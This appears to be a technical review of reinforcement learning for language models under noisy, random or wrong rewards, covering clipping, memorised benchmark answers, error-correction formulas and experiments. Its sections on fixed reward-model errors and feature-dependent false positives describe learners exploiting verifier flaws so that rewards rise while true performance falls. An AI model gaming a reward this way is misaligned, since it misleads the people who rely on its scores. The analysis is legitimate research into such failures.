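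In Chen and colleagues' runs, entropy consistently fell with clipping and rose without it, and accuracy could improve in both cases. A more concentrated policy helps only if the model already puts most of its probability on correct answers. When they trained the same Qwen model on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much. Clipping also kept training stable. Without it, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, but its gradients exploded around step 150 and performance collapsed.

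As an alternative explanation, Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models lose less from random rewards. They define the damage as the total advantage that correct responses would receive under exact grading minus the total they receive under random rewards. When n of G responses are correct, the average damage is n(G − n)/G. For 16 responses, this is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But n(G − n)/G is also the total advantage that the correct responses would receive under exact grading, so under random rewards they receive zero on average, however strong the model is. The analysis can explain why stronger models fluctuate less, and Chen and colleagues observe smoother curves for them, but it does not explain why these models would improve.

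Clipping can also help when rewards are noisy but informative. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, describes an experiment without ratio clipping in which randomly flipping grades lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points.

### Memorised answers

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) attributes the gains to benchmark problems in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen reproduced none of the endings and correctly answered 2.0%. These results are good evidence that Qwen had memorised MATH-500 problems.

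To test their explanation for the gains, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained on 700 of each kind. Accurate rewards improved Qwen steadily, while random rewards gave unstable and at best marginal gains. This fits their explanation, but besides being new, the problems differ from MATH-500 in having answers with many decimal places. The model had little chance of getting these answers exactly right, so it may have had no successful behavior for random rewards to strengthen.

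The memorisation and clipping explanations are also compatible. Wu and colleagues use the clipping bias to explain how the model comes to recall the answers. A memorised token may have a probability of 0.85, which is too high for the upper limit to have any effect. A token at 0.5, typical of their 10-step problems, is limited on both sides, at 0.4 and 0.6. However, the average push on the likely token is still zero until its probability falls below 0.68, so the push would be small if training rarely moves the token that far.

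Part of the gain may reflect an artificially low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the fixed text that marks the turns of a conversation, sharply lowered the untrained Qwen model's accuracy. Much of the improvement from training only restored the accuracy it had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar concern, comparing the starting scores in *Spurious Rewards* and other papers with official or standardised results. A single model whose score depends this much on formatting is weak evidence about training methods in general.

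*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for memorised answers inside the Qwen model that Shao and colleagues had trained. During training on incorrect rewards, the answers to MATH-500 became more predictable to the model, while the text as a whole became less predictable. Llama and OLMo did not show this divergence. Yan and colleagues traced the recall of answers mainly to layers 18 to 20, and could raise or lower performance on the contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening selected neurons there. This is good evidence that recall contributes to the score, but it does not explain how coin-flip rewards could strengthen recall. The model was trained on rewards for particular wrong answers, which, unlike coin flips, depend on the response and can have a nonzero expected gradient.

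### Replications with more runs

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the newest of these experiments, which also has the most runs. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, they trained two intermediate versions of OLMo-2 7B on random rewards and tested them on synthetic arithmetic problems. One version came from the end of general pre-training, and the other had been trained on 5 billion more tokens of more selective, task-focused data. They trained each version on its own stored responses and, separately, on the other's, with identical random rewards and 16 runs per combination.

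| Source of responses | Learner | Starting accuracy | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Both learners saw the same responses and rewards, so the difference between them must come from the models. Gains on newly generated problems also mean that leaked benchmark answers cannot fully explain the effect, and that it is not limited to Qwen.

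The best runs are much less informative than the means. If accuracy varies widely between runs, the best of 16 will be high even without a consistent tendency to improve, and identifying that run requires correct answers to test it on. Undirected changes can also raise a low starting accuracy on average, as the 0.15 example showed, so a mean gain of 13.7 points from a start of 13.5% does not prove that the update is biased.

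In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions in training with random tokens. One OLMo version's accuracy reached 68.5%, up from 20.5%, in the best of 32 runs when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Without the instruction, every recorded accuracy was between 14.5% and 23%. The prompt evidently determines which behaviour random updates can strengthen or weaken. A model that already has a useful but underused way of answering can improve a lot in a lucky run, even though the reward provides no information.

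Separating drift from luck using final accuracy would take very many runs. A more direct method would be to train the same starting model on one batch repeatedly, with new coin-flip rewards each time, and record how the parameters change. Averaging 1,000 such changes would shrink the random part about 32-fold and leave any consistent drift. Repeating the measurement without clipping would show how much of the drift clipping causes.

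## Reward errors that do not average to zero

A verifier marks an output right or wrong. On any given output, the mark can err in only one direction, so its errors do not average to zero and the guarantee for zero-mean noise does not apply. The learner may still move in the right direction, depending on whether the chance of a false mark is the same for all correct answers and the same for all wrong answers.

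### Marks flipped at random

The false-positive rate f is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and the false-negative rate m is the probability that it rejects a correct one. Suppose these rates are the same for all outputs and each flip is independent of everything else about the output. A correct answer then earns 1 − m on average, and a wrong one earns f. With r(y) equal to 1 or 0, one formula covers both cases:

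E[R | y] = f + (1 − f − m) r(y).

The average reward is a straight-line function of the true reward. The constant f is the same for every output, so it acts as a baseline and drops out of the expected gradient. The slope, J = 1 − f − m, is the retention factor, the share of the learning signal that the flips leave. (It is a single number, not the objective J(θ).) Writing g for the true gradient,

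E[ (R − b) ∇ log π(y) ] = J g.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the straight-line relation. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) derives the factor J for Dr. GRPO, the GRPO variant that does not divide by the standard deviation.

In the two-choice example, A is the correct answer and B is the wrong one. At θ = 0, the expected gradient is 0.25 times the difference between their average rewards.

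| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | A's average reward | B's average reward | J | Expected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.175 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.075 |

With error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, J is 0.7 and the learner moves toward A at 70% of the usual speed. When J is 0, the marks carry no more information than a coin flip. When J is negative, the learner moves toward the wrong answer. Reversing every mark would change a J of −0.3 to +0.3.

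A verifier's accuracy can be a poor guide to J. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a verifier that rejects every answer is right 95% of the time, but its false-negative rate is 1 and its J is 0.

The error rates can also differ between prompts. Each prompt's gradient is then multiplied by its own J, which can change the direction of the combined update, as GRPO's unequal weights do. For example, a checker that often rejects correct fractions reduces the influence of problems whose answers are fractions.

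A larger learning rate can make up for a constant J, unless the trainer penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. Many trainers set this penalty to β times the KL divergence from the starting policy and subtract it from the reward. The best policy under this penalty gives each output a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). Random flips replace r by Jr, which has the same effect as raising β to β/J. If a model starts at a success rate of 20% and β is 0.25, the best policy succeeds 93% of the time with exact marks, 80% with J = 0.7 and 45% with J = 0.3. El Mansouri and colleagues prove a similar result for GRPO. With a fixed β, flips lower the accuracy that training converges to, but this accuracy stays above the starting accuracy as long as J is positive.

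### Correcting the marks

If the trainer knows both rates, a simple formula removes the bias:

corrected reward = (observed mark − f) / J.

With error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, an accepted answer gets 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 ≈ −0.14. A's corrected reward averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and B's averages 0. The remaining errors average to zero for each output, so they leave the expected policy gradient unchanged. El Mansouri and colleagues adapted this formula from Natarajan and colleagues' work on training classifiers with mislabelled data, and Cai and colleagues also derive it.

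The correction increases the variance of the gradient. The corrected reward has an error variance of m(1 − m)/J² for correct answers and f(1 − f)/J² for wrong ones. In the example, these variances are 0.33 and 0.18, and they add 0.064 to the gradient variance, about as much as reward errors of ±0.5 do. With error rates of 0.3 and 0.4, J is 0.3 and the added gradient variance is 0.625, nearly ten times as much.

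However, the correction itself neither adds nor removes information. Subtracting f shifts every reward equally, which a baseline does anyway, and dividing by J enlarges every update by the same factor. The loss of information comes from the flips. If p is the model's success rate on a prompt and μ = f + Jp is the share of its answers that the verifier accepts, the rough rule for the effective share of the samples gives

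J² p(1 − p) / (μ(1 − μ)).

With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, the true reward explains about 50% of the variance in the noisy reward for a prompt that the model solves half the time. For a prompt with a 5% success rate, the share is 20%, and swapping the two error rates lowers it to 13%. False positives are more harmful on hard problems because most answers are wrong, so even a modest false positive rate can produce more wrongly accepted answers than correct ones.

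In GRPO, applying the correction before standardising the rewards does nothing, because standardising removes any shift or scaling. Both El Mansouri and colleagues and Cai and colleagues point this out. In large groups, the flips multiply GRPO's expected update for a prompt not by J but by

J √(p(1 − p)) / √(μ(1 − μ)),

because they change the standard deviation as well as the signal. This factor is the square root of the effective share. With rates of 0.1 and 0.2, it is 0.70 at a success rate of 50% but 0.45 at 5%, so noise partly cancels the extra weight that GRPO gives to hard prompts.

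El Mansouri and colleagues therefore correct the divisor too. They take the variance of the corrected rewards in a group, subtract the part due to the flips, and divide by the square root of the remainder. In a small group the remainder can be negative, in which case they replace it with a small positive number.

El Mansouri and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with GRPO and randomly flipped marks at rates of 0.2 and 0.1. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, it scored 78.4% with exact marks, 75.7% with flipped marks and 77.9% with both corrections. Correcting the rewards but not the divisor gave 75.4%, close to the score without correction, as expected from the algebra. With marks from a learned reward model, the same partial correction lowered the score from 76.5% to 72.8%. By their own algebra, the partial correction leaves every advantage unchanged, so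 this 3.7-point drop must come from variation between runs or implementation details, although they take it as confirmation that both parts are necessary. The full correction's gain in that comparison was 2.6 points, which is smaller than the drop and so is weak evidence on its own.

Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction that requires only the false-negative rate. It gives accepted answers a weight of m and rejected ones a weight of m − 1. Both weights equal the observed mark minus (1 − m), so this is the plain estimator with a fixed baseline of 1 − m. Its average is still J g, because a fixed baseline doesn't change the average. In their training runs, these weights replaced GRPO's standardised advantages. An improvement over GRPO could therefore come from not dividing by the standard deviation, or from the high baseline, which Chung and colleagues found could keep a learner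 from settling too early.

### Experiments with random flips

El Mansouri and colleagues ran their widest tests of random flips with Dr. GRPO, redrawing the errors independently for each response. The next table gives final accuracy against the true answers, in percent. J = 0.7 corresponds to flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2, and J = 0.3 to rates of 0.3 and 0.4.

| Model and test | Exact marks | J = 0.7 | J = 0.7, corrected | J = 0.3 | J = 0.3, corrected |
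|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 62.2 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9 | 39.7 | 43.3 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8 | 51.0 | 51.7 | 52.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2 | 39.5 | 45.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |

The correction raised the score in every row. In Dr. GRPO it only divides the advantages by J, so it amounts to a larger learning rate and a weaker KL penalty relative to the reward. Lowering the penalty without estimating any error rates might have the same effect, but the experiments do not test this. The corrected Llama-3.2-1B beat the version trained on exact marks by more than five points at J = 0.7. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. Since the two runs have the same expected gradient at any given policy, the difference must come from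 the added variance or from chance.

Cai and colleagues ran a similar test at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, with five random seeds. They measured the chance that at least one of eight answers was correct. On this measure, both of their corrections beat uncorrected training on the Qwen and Llama models and came close to training with exact marks.

Gupta and Joshi describe a coding experiment in which Rad and colleagues varied J across its whole range. The model learned when J was positive, did not learn at zero and collapsed below zero, as the theory predicts. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, against 20.8 with exact marks. This order fits the effective-share formula, because a model with such low scores writes mostly wrong programs.

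Flips can also affect a whole group of responses at once. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed. With probability p, they reversed every test result for every response in the group, drawing again at random each time the problem came up.

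Reversing a whole group turns each advantage A into −A and leaves the divisor unchanged. If a group is reversed with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A, so the expected update, ignoring clipping, is multiplied by J = 1 − 2p. The model scored 0.487 before training and 0.890 after training with exact tests, averaged over two late evaluations. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than 0.01, reversing 30% lowered it by 0.02, and reversing 40% or more lowered it substantially. The validation set has only 90 problems, and the 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

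Reversing individual responses did more damage at the same J of 0.8. The final scores for p = 0.1 were:

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (exact tests) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results in the group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results for one response | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Each result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Many of these entries come from one or two runs, so the order of neighbouring rows is uncertain. But the gap between group and individual flips has a good explanation. Suppose all eight responses to a problem are correct. Reversing the whole group leaves the rewards equal, so the update is zero with or without the reversal. Flipping responses independently at 10% makes the rewards differ in 57% of such groups, and GRPO then scales that meaningless difference up to full-sized advantages. As the model improves,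 more groups consist entirely of correct responses, and this kind of noise makes up more of the training signal.

Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions instead. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% with 40% of the questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. J is only 0.2 at that rate. If the same questions stay flipped throughout training, J is −1 for those questions and 1 for the others, and the learner can do well only because learning carries over between questions. A policy with separate parameters for each question would learn the wrong answers to the flipped ones.

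### Errors fixed to an output

A learned reward model makes mostly the same error each time it grades a given response, even if its errors average to zero across responses.

Timor and colleagues give the consequence for policies that act over many steps. Let B(θ) be the expected discounted sum of the fixed errors along a trajectory. For an estimate ĝ averaged over K trajectories,

E[ĝ] = g + ∇B(θ),

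E‖ĝ − g‖² = Var[ĝ⁽¹⁾]/K + ‖∇B(θ)‖²,

where ĝ⁽¹⁾ is the estimate from a single trajectory. The second term is the squared bias, which averaging leaves unchanged. The bias comes from the gradient of the average error, so an average error of zero does not remove it. In the two-choice example with fixed errors of −0.6 on A and +0.6 on B, B(θ) is zero at θ = 0, but its gradient is −0.3. The mean squared error of the gradient estimate is 0.1525 with one sample and 0.0906 with 100, and no number of samples brings it below 0.09.

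With more outputs, the learner has more errors to exploit. Suppose there are 1,000 equally good outputs with a true reward of 0, and the reward model's error on each is drawn once from a standard normal distribution. The errors average nearly zero, but the expected gradient raises the probability of every output whose error is above the policy's current average. As that average rises, fewer outputs exceed it, and the policy ends at the output with the largest error, typically about 3.2. The observed reward rises from about 0 to 3.2, while the true reward stays at 0. If the errors were redrawn from the same distribution each time an output was scored, the expected gradient would be zero throughout.

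With a million outputs, the largest error would still be only about 4.9, so the harm grows slowly with the number of outputs. A KL penalty also limits the harm. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the best policy in this example favours overrated outputs only moderately, and the average reward error of the outputs it samples is about 1 instead of 3.2.

Using several reward models helps to the extent that their errors are independent. Averaging nine independent models would cut the largest error from 3.2 to about 1.1. But Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges are equivalent to only about two independent votes, which would cut the error only to about 2.3.

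Fixed errors do not prevent learning if the outputs differ in true reward. Suppose the true rewards in the example also have a standard deviation of 1. The highest observed reward is then about 4.6, and on average half of that is true reward. The learner therefore gains 2.3 in true reward, compared with 3.2 for a learner trained on exact rewards.

A language model rarely produces the same long response twice, so it can seldom learn that one particular response is overrated. If a response's error were unrelated to its content, errors on different responses would mostly cancel, much as errors drawn afresh each time do. But the model can exploit fixed errors that many responses share, such as errors on a particular final answer or on responses with some common feature.

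### Wrong answer keys

Suppose the answer key for a maths problem is wrong. An otherwise perfect checker then rejects every correct answer, so m is 1, and accepts every output that matches the key. This makes J equal to −f, where f is the share of wrong outputs that match the key. J is almost zero if the key is a random number, because the model hardly ever produces that number, but clearly negative if the key is a common mistake.

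J also doesn't show that reward errors can push the learner toward one wrong answer and away from all other answers, including the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.4, a particular mistake with probability 0.3, and other wrong answers with probability 0.3, and the answer key lists that mistake as correct. Then f is 0.5 and J is −0.5. For a softmax policy over answers, the expected gradient is +0.21 for the mistake, −0.12 for the correct answer and −0.09 for the other wrong answers combined.

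Zhu and Kang (2026) tested such keys in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They started from the wrong-answer dataset that Shao and colleagues had built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own mistakes. Many of its keys turned out to be correct, because some problems had several valid answers and the original check had missed equivalent answers in other formats. Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the data and used GRPO to train the same Qwen model on the remaining 12,769 problems, which had wrong keys.

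After training on wrong keys, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct keys. The gap was 10.0 points on problems from AIME and 8.5 points on problems from AMC, both American mathematics competitions. The model did about as well as, or slightly worse than, one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. During training it earned about two and a half times as much reward as the model with correct keys, as one would expect if the wrong keys are answers it already tends to give. The drop in score grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

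Random integers as keys did more harm, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. J is close to zero here, so it does not explain the drop. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards may contribute. If one of 16 responses happens to match the key, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9, so these rare matches produce large updates toward whatever those responses contained.

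Changes to the algorithm did not help. With half of the keys wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to GRPO, including Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which was given the true noise rates. All five ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct keys. A correction of the kind described above cannot repair a wrong key. It is an increasing function of the mark, so it can change the size of the rewards but not which of two outputs earns more.

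Human errors had similar effects. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions to be translated into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

### Errors that depend on a feature of the response

The most harmful false positives are those that the learner can cause. Suppose a verifier marks perfectly except that it accepts any response with a certain feature, and 1% of the model's wrong answers have that feature. The false-positive rate is then 1% and J is 0.99. Each response with the feature earns a reward of 1, so the learner produces more of them. As more of its wrong answers have the feature, the false-positive rate approaches 100% and J approaches zero. Measuring J on the starting model's outputs would not reveal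 this problem.

How fast this happens depends on how common the feature is at first and how much extra reward it brings. Suppose the model's honest attempts succeed 85% of the time. A shortcut that always gives a wrong answer is worth learning if the verifier always accepts it, but not if the verifier accepts it half the time, because it then earns only 0.5 on average.

Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues found this pattern with errors injected into arithmetic tasks. The accuracy loss followed the product of the feature's initial frequency and its reward advantage. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. With another feature, it stalled at 64.3%. The model did not exploit an error that occurred only half the time.

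Language models used as verifiers can have the same weakness even when no one injects errors. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached a score of 0.871, close to its 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, so missed successes were not the main problem. These are single runs and do not show what the model exploited, but exploitable false positives would make rewards rise while performance fell.

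Cai and colleagues compared a rule-based checker with a language-model judge on six maths benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at an average of 25.2% and reached 41.1% with the checker but only 29.6% with the judge. Llama-3.2-3B started at 12.6% and rose to 15.9% with the checker but fell to 8.7% with the judge.

### Good enough or destructive

Plesner and colleagues tested a different kind of error from Zhu and Kang, so their results only seem to contradict each other. The two kinds differ in whether the error is independent of the output once the output's true mark is known.

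In the controlled experiments of Plesner and colleagues, the decision to reverse a group's rewards does not depend on the programs in it and is made anew each time the problem comes up. Better programs therefore earn more on average whenever the reversal probability p is below 0.5. Plesner and colleagues state that these experiments do not model a verifier's persistent blind spots. They also tested a 4-billion-parameter judge, whose errors can depend on the program, and the final result was far below that with exact tests.

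With Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys, the error depends on the output. Of all the wrong answers to a problem, the checker accepts only the one in the key, and it accepts that answer on every pass through the data. More samples would only make the model more likely to give that answer.

The error rates also differ. The losses of 8 to 10 points come from data in which every key is wrong, while the small losses come from flip rates of up to 30%. With 10% wrong keys, Zhu and Kang measured a loss of only 1.5 points. The tasks and models differ too, so a direct comparison would require testing both kinds of error at the same rate, on the same task and model.

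Whether wrong answer keys are "destructive" also depends on what the trained model is compared with. The model trained entirely on wrong keys still beat the untrained one when each had a single attempt per problem. With several attempts each, it did up to 6.1 points worse than the untrained model, which suggests that training had narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

### What the retention factor does not explain

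For errors that are independent of the output, J gives the direction and size of the expected update, but it predicts final scores poorly. In the table above, flips with J = 0.3 lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 27 points and Llama-3.2-3B's by 0.2 points on the same test. Gupta and Joshi report a more extreme case from Lv and colleagues, in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were flipped on 30% of the questions. J was 0.4 there, so the theory predicts only slower learning, and Qwen2.5-7B learned well at a J of 0.2.

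Differences in variance could account for some of this. At J = 0.3 and a success rate of 50%, the effective share of the samples is only about 9%, so a run of fixed length may end before the errors average out. Random updates can also do more damage to a model that already performs well, and El Mansouri and colleagues trained without ratio clipping, so nothing limited large changes in the way clipping would have. We cannot predict which model will fail from any of these explanations.

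Ranking reward models by J is even harder. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated error rates for two of them from about 750 correct and 750 altered answers. AceMath-7B-RM had rates of 0.020 and 0.392, for a J of 0.59, and a Llama-based reward model had rates of 0.216 and 0.324, for a J of 0.46. Yet Llama-3.2-1B reached only 52.5% on GSM8K with AceMath-7B-RM, compared with 64.0% with the Llama-based reward model. One possible reason is that the altered answers, which the researchers made by changing numbers in correct solutions, do not resemble the mistakes a model makes in training. Another is that a reward model's errors depend on the response, so two rates cannot describe them.

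Cai and colleagues accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on the format, and always gave the same response the same reward. Correct answers still earned an average reward of 0.95 or 0.55, compared with 0.2 for wrong ones, so the expected gradient should have favoured correct answers. But uncorrected GRPO lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. The two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. Neither can change which answers earn more, so the cause must be something else they changed, such as the division by the standard deviation, the baseline or the size of the updates. Training on the uncorrected rewards without the division, and then with a different baseline or learning rate, would show which of these is responsible.
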